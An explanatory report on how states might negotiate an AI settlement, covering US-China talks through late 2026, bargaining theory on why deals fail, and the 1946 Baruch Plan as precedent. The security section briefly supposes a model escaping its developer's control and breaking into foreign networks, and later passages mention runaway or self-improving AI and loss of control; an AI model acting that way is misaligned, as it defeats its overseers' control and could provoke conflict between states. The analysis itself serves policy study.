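# Negotiating an international settlement among states after transformative AI

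## What would states have to settle, and where do talks stand?

An international settlement on AI would be a set of linked agreements among states on security, who may build or hold powerful AI, and how to divide the gains. It is meant for a time when AI can do most of what skilled people do and a few states have far more of it than the rest. No such settlement exists, and the closest thing to a negotiation so far is a series of official talks between the United States and China. These began in 2024 and resumed in 2026, but have made little progress beyond defining terms.

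### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI able to change economies and military power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the definition is based on effects, a government could be certain that it had such a system only once the effects began to show. This is a problem for states that want to sign an agreement beforehand. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.

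The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, much more loosely, as its preferred name for AI in general. When an American official speaks of an agreement on SI, the term includes the chatbots and military software of 2026 as well as any more powerful AI that may follow.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Diplomats care about it because it is physical. Anyone can copy software almost for free, but a large data centre is hard to hide and its chips come from very few factories. One government can therefore count another's compute, or withhold compute from it, far more easily than it can control the spread of ideas. Verification, in which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement, would probably start with compute.

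### Security, nonproliferation and distribution

On security, states would have to promise not to use AI to attack, sabotage or coerce one another. An attack might be a cyber operation run by AI or a strike by weapons that AI directs. Sabotage is a particular worry in an AI race, because a state that sees a rival about to pull ahead may want to wreck the rival's data centres or corrupt its models first. A state could coerce another just by credibly threatening either. Security promises would also need to cover accidents, because if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into a foreign network, the victims may well mistake it for an attack by the developer's home state.

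Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is about who may build or hold which systems. Negotiators would need a line between permitted and forbidden AI. They could base it on training compute or on what a system can do in tests, and they would have to redraw it as methods improve. They would also have to decide how to treat open-weight models. Developers publish these models for anyone with enough hardware to run, and nobody can recall them after release.

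Distribution covers the income from AI, access to the best systems, and resources that AI might bring within reach, such as minerals on the deep seabed or in space. A government might ask for money, access, or a vote on how others use the technology. A vote has one advantage over money and access, which the provider can cut off at any time unless the recipient has some say.

States would quickly run into trouble if they negotiated these matters one at a time. Suppose the leader asks a follower, meaning a state close enough behind to catch up, to close its most advanced programme. The follower would lose its protection against the leader, so it will want guarantees, inspection rights and probably some limits on the leader as well. It would also give up a large future income, so it will want a share of the proceeds. Every state will compare the terms with its outside option, which is what it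 can expect without an agreement, and if the leader offers neither protection nor a share, the follower may do better by continuing to build. It will also ask whether a stronger partner would still keep its word in ten years, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on an exchange of this kind. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Many of these states believe the nuclear powers have kept that promise poorly.

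The links also make a deal harder to reach. Giving other states full access to the strongest models would spread the capability that nonproliferation is meant to contain. A pledge not to attack reassures nobody if the state making it may be secretly building something unknown. Limits on building would tend to preserve the ranking of states at signing, which the leading state would accept more readily than the others.

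Reuters reported in September 2026 that a blog affiliated with Chinese state media had criticised the American AI company Anthropic and argued that any limits on frontier AI (the most capable systems) should apply equally to Chinese and American models. The effect of equal limits would depend heavily on where they were set. A ceiling above China's best models but below America's would bind only the United States, while a freeze on further progress would bind both countries and leave China permanently behind.

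### Who has what in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, although Reuters reports that Chinese firms have unveiled products they describe as similar to Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. The gap in chips may be larger. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He said the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier product from the American chip designer Nvidia, and that they have ordered few of them while China builds up its own suppliers. Bessent was defending export controls, so he had a stake in the estimate. Most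 of the United Nations' 193 member states have no frontier developer. They can buy access to American models or download Chinese ones, but either way they depend on other people's decisions.

### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet on the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the White House called the discussion candid and constructive in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The American research institution Brookings gives a less positive account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reporting that the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

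The subject returned under Donald Trump, who agreed with Xi at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Expectations for the first meeting were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the two sides might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, citing Reuters).

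That meeting took place as part of trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent then told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网).

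The formal announcement came at the end of the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) sets out its wording on AI. The Chinese government released its version through Xinhua, its official news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two versions match closely in substance but use different names for the technology.

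| | American wording, from Berkowitz | Chinese wording, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
| Hotline | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a communication channel for AI-related incidents |

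According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese announcement uses the ordinary term throughout. The difference does no harm while American officials use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, but it could matter if a later administration took the term literally and argued that the channel covered only systems beyond human ability.

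A more serious gap is that nobody has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

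At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Both governments seem to have known that they had left much unsettled. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account with links to Chinese state media. The commentary listed the likely topics: common risk levels, including which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control; rules on what to report, how fast, and what happens if a government fails to report; and a larger voice for other countries. Bessent gave a list that only partly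 overlapped with this one in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise presented Shenzhen as the place where the new dialogue would continue.

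Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. In AsiaOne's report of the interview, he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that SI makes, then of barring autonomy in "major military actions", and later of no "major military operation" starting without a human. The wording matters because some existing defences, such as the guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, can fire without a human decision each time. A rule about all military decisions would forbid that, but a rule about only major operations would not.

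The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's own view, not as one of the points agreed, and does not mention weapons or military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The evidence for a joint commitment on military AI is therefore one American official's description and a general remark by Xi that is consistent with it.

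There is no confirmation that the officials' dialogue met in November. Xinhua mentioned no session in its readout of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards were about what the two leaders had agreed. On 24 November, an opinion article on the Chinese financial news site Caixin, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still had a caption describing the next round as scheduled for that month. Officials may have talked on the margins of the summit without announcing it.

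### How far this is from a settlement

On security, the two governments have a channel and an understanding, though they have not published rules for the channel or the text of the understanding. Both could be useful. For example, a quick call might stop one side from mistaking a runaway model for an act of war. But neither government has promised to refrain from AI-enabled sabotage or coercion, or accepted any form of verification.

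The United States and China have agreed nothing on nonproliferation, and the United States is acting alone. An American rule that further restricts China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis. The restrictions extend to chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead. The questions that Brookings says the two governments still have to address include most of what a nonproliferation agreement would cover: the approach to open-source models, Chinese access to American models and the dialogue's relationship to chip controls.

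The United States and China have hardly discussed how the benefits of AI should be distributed. Their September texts mention those benefits as a topic for discussion but don't say who should receive them. Other governments care about this a good deal. Consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use their own AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A US-China agreement on safety alone would leave out the top priority of most governments.

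Researchers outside government have published draft treaties that go much further than anything official. The Asia Society, an American institution that studies US–China relations, expects a looser arrangement than a single arms-control treaty. Its report, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, foresees a process of at least one to two years, ending in several layers of technical and political contact and a few narrow confidence-building measures. These would begin with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

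Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will take up some of the time they could spend on AI, because the current trade truce expires on 10 January. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters for the AsiaOne analysis that he did not expect very big progress there, and that stability would be enough.

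## Why might states miss a deal that would benefit them all?

Bargaining theory gives reason to think that a deal exists which both Washington and Beijing would want, despite their slow progress. Conflict harms both sides, so some peaceful division will usually leave both better off than fighting. Bargaining theorists try to explain why states sometimes fail to reach one.

### What each side can get without a deal

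The usual starting point is *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) imagined two people who could gain by cooperating and asked how much each should expect. He set the value of not cooperating, their outside option, at zero and measured other outcomes as gains over it. He then set conditions for a reasonable solution. The two people should never settle on terms if other terms would give both of them more. If their positions are alike, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen anyway should make no difference. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to pick the terms that maximize the product of the two gains. If the two can pay each other in money, each ends up with the same profit over their outside option.

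Suppose a leader and a follower have 100 to divide, and that without a deal the leader would get 60 and the follower 20. If they share the extra 20 from a deal equally, the leader gets 70 and the follower 30. If the leader first raises what it would get without a deal to 70, the split becomes 75 to 25, although the total is still 100. A government that expects to negotiate over AI later therefore has a reason to build more of it now.

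In Nash's 1950 theory, bargainers always reach agreement, so it cannot explain why real ones sometimes don't. Nash assumed that both bargainers were highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without consent, which is untrue of armed states. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats matter.

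### Three ways to miss a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states fight when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. He considered two states, A and B, in dispute over something worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both states would prefer to war any peaceful division that gives A more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. This is the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war. Because such deals exist, a state's potential gain from war and the lack of a world government to stop it are not enough to explain why it fights. Fearon found three possible reasons why the two sides might not reach a deal in this range: they have secrets they have reason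 to lie about, they cannot be trusted to keep their promises, or they cannot divide what they are disputing.

He showed how private information can prevent a deal with an example in which two states must divide $100. A war would cost each of them $20, and the winner would take everything. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know would resolve the disagreement, but a state can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so its rival has reason to doubt what it says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, but days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

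States hide their strengths too. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not share its reasoning without giving away its plans.

AI is likely to make this worse. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show which algorithms are running inside it, as Oscar Delaney points out in *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A government that demonstrated a cyberattack to prove its skill might also show its rival which flaws to repair. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation unaware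 that an enemy was already inside its networks. Both sides could then expect to win. Ordinary misjudgement may matter as much as secrecy, though, since Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their military chances because the other side stood firm.

A deal can be harder to reach when the good in dispute cannot be divided. In an AI race, for example, only one state can be first to superintelligence. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations, since states can usually add payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even when a prize is indivisible, the obstacle is commitment. If one side would win a war over the prize with probability 0.6, both sides would do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. But the loser of the draw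 could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

States may also miss a deal because they can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon compared some states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each gladly shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Concessions create a similar problem when they give the other side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use the advantage to demand more. Conceding advanced chips or the weights of a strong model (the numbers that store what it has learned) carries the same risk.

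Powell argued that all these commitment problems have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting their terms instead of fighting. A sudden jump is much more dangerous. By this reasoning, it would be safer for the leading state to sell chips in small lots than to hand over its best model all at once.

### An example with ten periods

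Suppose a leader and a follower divide 100 in each of ten periods, or 1,000 in all. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10 once from the fighting, win or lose. Fighting is therefore worth 490 to each on average, while a peaceful even split is worth 500.

Now suppose that from period two onwards the leader would win a fight with probability 0.9, perhaps because its AI has begun to speed up its weapons research. The remaining nine periods are worth 900, so the follower's one-in-ten chance of winning is worth 90, or 80 after the cost of fighting. The leader therefore needs to concede only 80 in total over those nine periods, and the follower will accept because fighting would bring no more. In period one, the leader can offer at most that period's full 100. The follower can expect at most 180 from peace, compared with 490 from conflict, so it fights or sabotages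 the leader's programme in period one.

| Outcome | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in period one | 490 | 490 |
| Even split, kept for all ten periods | 500 | 500 |
| Follower takes all of period one, leader sets the terms afterwards | 820 | 180 |

Neither state in this example has made a mistake or is hiding information. The follower doesn't expect an attack in period two, since the leader would also prefer to avoid the losses from fighting. As Fearon explained, a declining state in this position goes to war because of the peace it would later have to accept. Better intelligence would not prevent the war, and might make war more likely. Powell partly explains the approach to the Second World War this way. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more certain that they would rather fight him than satisfy him.

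Powell's own test allows the follower slightly more, because it assumes only that the leader will never accept less than it could win by force, not that it drives the hardest possible bargain. From period two, the leader could win 800 by force. That leaves the follower 100 of the remaining 900, or 200 in total with the first period's 100. In Powell's analysis, fighting follows when the rise in what the stronger state could secure by force exceeds the surplus that peace would save. Here the rise is 310, from 490 to 800, and the surplus is only 20.

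Researchers disagree about how realistic a jump to 0.9 is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects the first state with human-level general AI to gain some military advantage, but considers that advantage uncertain and easy to overstate. Fearon himself is doubtful, and Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

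In the example, a much smaller shift would still give the follower reason to fight, since it does better to fight once the leader's later chance of winning passes about 0.56, or 0.58 on Powell's test. Doubts about the size of the advantage are therefore only mildly reassuring. Nuclear weapons matter more, because they make fighting more destructive. If the leader's later chance of winning were still 0.9 and the leader set the terms, the follower would accept peace only if conflict did it more than 400 in damage, or two-fifths of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. Sabotage might harm the follower far less, although it would also achieve less, since a wrecked data centre only delays the leader.

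Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that either might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, as Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term*, so the example shows only that a well-informed and sensible follower could choose to fight, not how likely that is.

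Powell's main model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but he also shows that a ruling faction may reject a deal that is good for its country if war would improve the faction's chances of staying in power. He also points out that staying ready for war indefinitely costs money. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An endless AI race would put similar pressure on whichever state found it hardest to keep up.

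### What a binding promise would change

If the leader could bind itself in period one, any deal worth between 490 and 510 to the follower would suit both sides. The simplest is an even split, which would give the leader 500 instead of the 490 it would get from conflict. The leader would therefore gain from being bound.

The difficulty comes in period two, when the leader can break the agreement and offer the follower the bare minimum. It would then receive 820 over the nine remaining periods, compared with 450 if it kept to the even split. To deter the leader, a penalty would have to exceed 370, which is over a third of everything the two states began with.

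In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might credibly make a narrower promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A public pledge is weak because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to. Spending money up front to show good faith proves little, because a leading state with aggressive aims would also spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about an escrow, in which the leading state deposits assets that it recovers if it keeps its promise and loses if it doesn't, but a deposit that looks enormous today might seem trivial after years of AI-driven growth. They also point out that a sincere president cannot guarantee what the next one will do, or even be sure how he himself will feel once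 he has overwhelming power.

The leader could instead limit the shift in power. Fearon noted that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength. He saw an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. Suppose the leader in the example shared enough compute to limit its later chance of winning to 0.55. If the follower took all of period one, it could then expect 495 from peace, slightly more than from conflict, and the leader would get 505. The follower would not have to trust a promise about its share, because its remaining strength would protect it. But the leader would have to share most of its advantage, and would spread dangerous capabilities in the process.

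### Would abundance make agreement easier?

Optimists expect AI to create so much wealth that even a small share would be worth having. Delaney thinks a guaranteed share of a superabundant economy would be very attractive compared with the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues, who are much more worried about the race, also accept that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict.

Larger gains alone are not enough to secure a deal. Suppose that from period two the amount to divide rises from 100 to 10,000 a period, and the leader promises the follower a tenth. Together with the first period's 100, the follower would get 9,100, which is eighteen times its share of the old economy. But an even chance of winning everything would be worth about 45,000. If the follower values every unit equally, it will still fight, because the value of winning has grown along with the offer.

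The optimists must also assume that both the follower's and the leader's wants have limits. If 9,000 would already cover nearly everything the follower cares about, gambling it for a chance at 90,000 makes little sense. A leader content with 81,000 has little reason to break its promise to get the remaining 9,000, but one that wants everything could take advantage of a contented follower, which would not fight hard for more. Limited wants seem a fair assumption about consumption, since very rich people do get less out of each extra dollar, but a much less convincing one about military power.

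Political scientists distinguish a state's absolute gains (how much it gets) from its relative gains (how much it gets compared with others). A strong concern for relative gains can cancel out the benefits of abundance. Suppose the follower gets a tenth of the new wealth and the leader gets the rest. If the follower counts every nine units the leader gains as a loss of one unit to itself, it is no better off than if the boom had never happened. If both states cared only about their relative position, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would have nothing to negotiate about.

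Governments do not seem to be that extreme, since the United States and China still trade on a large scale. But the United States gives up chip sales to hold China back, which is hard to explain by absolute gains alone. If a state minds being behind because it fears what the leader will do with its advantage, this is the commitment problem again, and credible limits on the leader would reduce the fear. If it wants first place for prestige, neither money nor guarantees will help much, because only one state can be first.

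### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

If nobody can yet tell who will come out ahead, every state has a reason to protect itself against coming second. In the example, if the two states are still equal and either might become the leader, keeping the peace without a binding agreement gives each an even chance of ending with 820 or 180, which averages 500. A binding even split gives each 500 for certain. Any state that dislikes risk should want this split, because it provides the same average without the risk. Once the leader knows that it is the leader, the same agreement will give it 320 less than it would get without one.

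Uncertainty can also make promises easier to believe. Patell and Guest argue that America's rivals do not know whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain it, or whether the United States would use that advantage to crush them. A rival with all these doubts may need only modest reassurance to refrain from attacking. If it also expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance only has to last until then.

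Shared danger may help an early agreement last. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two blocs whose race could end in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. The more an agreement reduces that risk, the more a state loses by abandoning it. In the ten-period example, though, the leader would stay in the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 45 per cent, assuming that breaking the even split would bring it 820 but restart a race in which it could lose everything.

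The main objection to this case for early agreement is that states would set the terms before knowing which of them will come out ahead, and one of them will reopen the terms once they know. Insurance works because a court can make the lucky pay their premiums, but no court can hold a state with the world's most powerful AI to its agreements. Powell's analysis implies that a large enough shift in power will always tempt the state that gains from it to break its word, and the other side can foresee this when it signs. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem over the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, when they disagreed about who should give up what first.

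Some states today also know more than others about who is likely to win. The United States is ahead, and its government may learn about unreleased models that the Chinese government has never heard of. A state that privately expects to win has little use for a deal that insures it against losing, and eagerness to sign could look like an admission of weakness. The terms will also become outdated. A pause, for example, becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows, so even honest parties would have to renegotiate. The leading state could then present its demands for better terms as a technical update.

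Early agreement therefore looks most useful for measures that change what each side can do. If the leader only promised now to share income in ten years, the follower would have to rely on the leader's goodwill just when the leader least needed the follower's goodwill. The follower would have something to bargain with when talks reopened if chips were already installed on its territory, or if inspectors were already working in the leader's data centres.

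## Why did the 1946 Baruch Plan fail?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to put the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority, after which the United States would give up its atomic bombs. No other country had any at the time. The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal five days later, and the talks had effectively failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The episode is probably the closest precedent for a settlement on AI, because influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a new technology before their rival caught up.

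### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. Historians call their work the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

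Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered and rejected a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors. Making fuel for a power station involves nearly the same steps as making it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. One type of uranium plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. The work would be too dull to attract good scientists, and inspectors could not search for a factory that used a principle unknown to them.

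The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the most dangerous plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate safer reactors with fuel leased from the Authority. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore.

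The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the system broke down. Each state's protection would come partly from the plants and stockpiles on its own territory, much as a state behind in an AI race might rely on chips already installed within its borders.

The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a different isotope that would make it very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised this idea at once, and it never became a reliable safeguard. The consultants also left the timetable to diplomats and did not say when the United States should stop making bombs, although they recognised that the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls".

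### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch's speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international Authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could protect a violator with its veto, a power the great powers had secured only a year earlier. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing bombs only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

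Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about AI. They think Baruch's fight over the veto was a mistake. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which the other powers could make without a vote. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann said so at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to back down.

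On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported home that evening that Gromyko had read out a draft treaty under which states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider how to organise control and sanctions.

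The Soviet position on inspection later softened a little, at least in public. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, Stalin approved a proposal the next month for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

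At the end of December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union then blocked it with its veto in the Security Council. There was also some disagreement among the ten states that voted in favor. According to a covering letter in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the drafting committee could not agree on the veto clauses, even though the Soviet delegate was no longer taking part in its discussions.

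### Who would be exposed at each step

Baruch left the exact stages to a future charter, but his speech and the Acheson–Lilienthal report make the general order clear.

| Order | Step | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| American | The United States explains enough atomic science for others to judge the plan | American: a rival might get a bomb up to a year sooner |
| American | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium deposits | Soviet: the survey could reveal targets for American bombers |
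| American | The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | Soviet: Moscow gives up its route to a bomb while America still has bombs |
| American | The United States gives up its bombs | American: a secret Soviet programme may have survived |
| Soviet | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | American: it loses its main counterweight to the Soviet army |
| Soviet | States work out controls and sanctions | American: it has little left to offer if Moscow refuses inspectors |

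The survey was the first problem for Moscow. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got, or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Washington could then have left the process with a list of Soviet sites, and Moscow could not have made them secret again. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Moscow had reason to fear it, since several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

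Gromyko's proposal to disarm before setting up inspections put the United States in a similar position. American conventional forces were going home, and officials saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and the Soviet Union had then objected to inspectors, the Americans could not have checked for a secret Soviet programme. They would still have known how to build new bombs, which gave Moscow a reason to doubt that American disarmament would last.

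The United States and the Soviet Union could hardly make small, matching concessions in 1946, because only the United States had bombs, while the Soviet Union had secrets and a large army. This changed after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and a speaker in the UN General Assembly could describe a plan for both countries to remove the fuel from their weapons at the same moment. By then the Cold War was well under way, and the two sides still reached no agreement.

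Even with fairer stages, the plan might have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without Stalin seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's survival.

### A handful of bombs and a leaking secret

In January 1946 the United States had only about seven atomic bombs, though one group of military planners assumed it had 196. The arsenal grew to 13 by the end of 1947 and 50 by 1948. Truman did not clearly know the number in 1946, and was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the following year how few there were. By destroying seven bombs, the United States would have given up little firepower compared with what it built later. But serious talks might have revealed how weak its deterrent was, which gave Washington its own reason to avoid openness.

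Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained much of the technical information the Americans were trying to protect. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the American bomb programme with the British team, passed on details of its work. A Wilson Center study of Soviet espionage describes how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what Fuchs and other spies supplied. The Soviet secret police also printed 30,000 translated copies of a primer on the bomb that the US government had published.

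Soviet espionage made the American offer less attractive. Washington proposed to release scientific information in stages, and Stalin's spies were already stealing some of it. Soviet engineers still had to build the factories themselves, and in 1946 they were struggling with their first reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale.

American officials also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. Senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, usually said twenty. Groves won many of these arguments because he controlled the secret information, including details of an American effort to buy up the world's uranium. A government that expects a twenty-year monopoly has little reason to make large concessions for an agreement that would end it. Williams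 (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that America could insist on its terms because "we've got it and they haven't".

### Competing explanations

The commitment problem explains much of the failure. The United States could not bind itself to complete the plan's last stage, and the Soviet Union could not prove that it had no hidden programme. The balance of power was also about to shift in the Soviet Union's favour, which gave the United States a motive to attack first. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with strong pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war.

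Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war, the country had few bombs, planners did not know where to aim them, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. Groves's bad forecast of Soviet progress probably also made an attack less likely. With good information, Washington might have been more willing to make a deal, but also more willing to attack.

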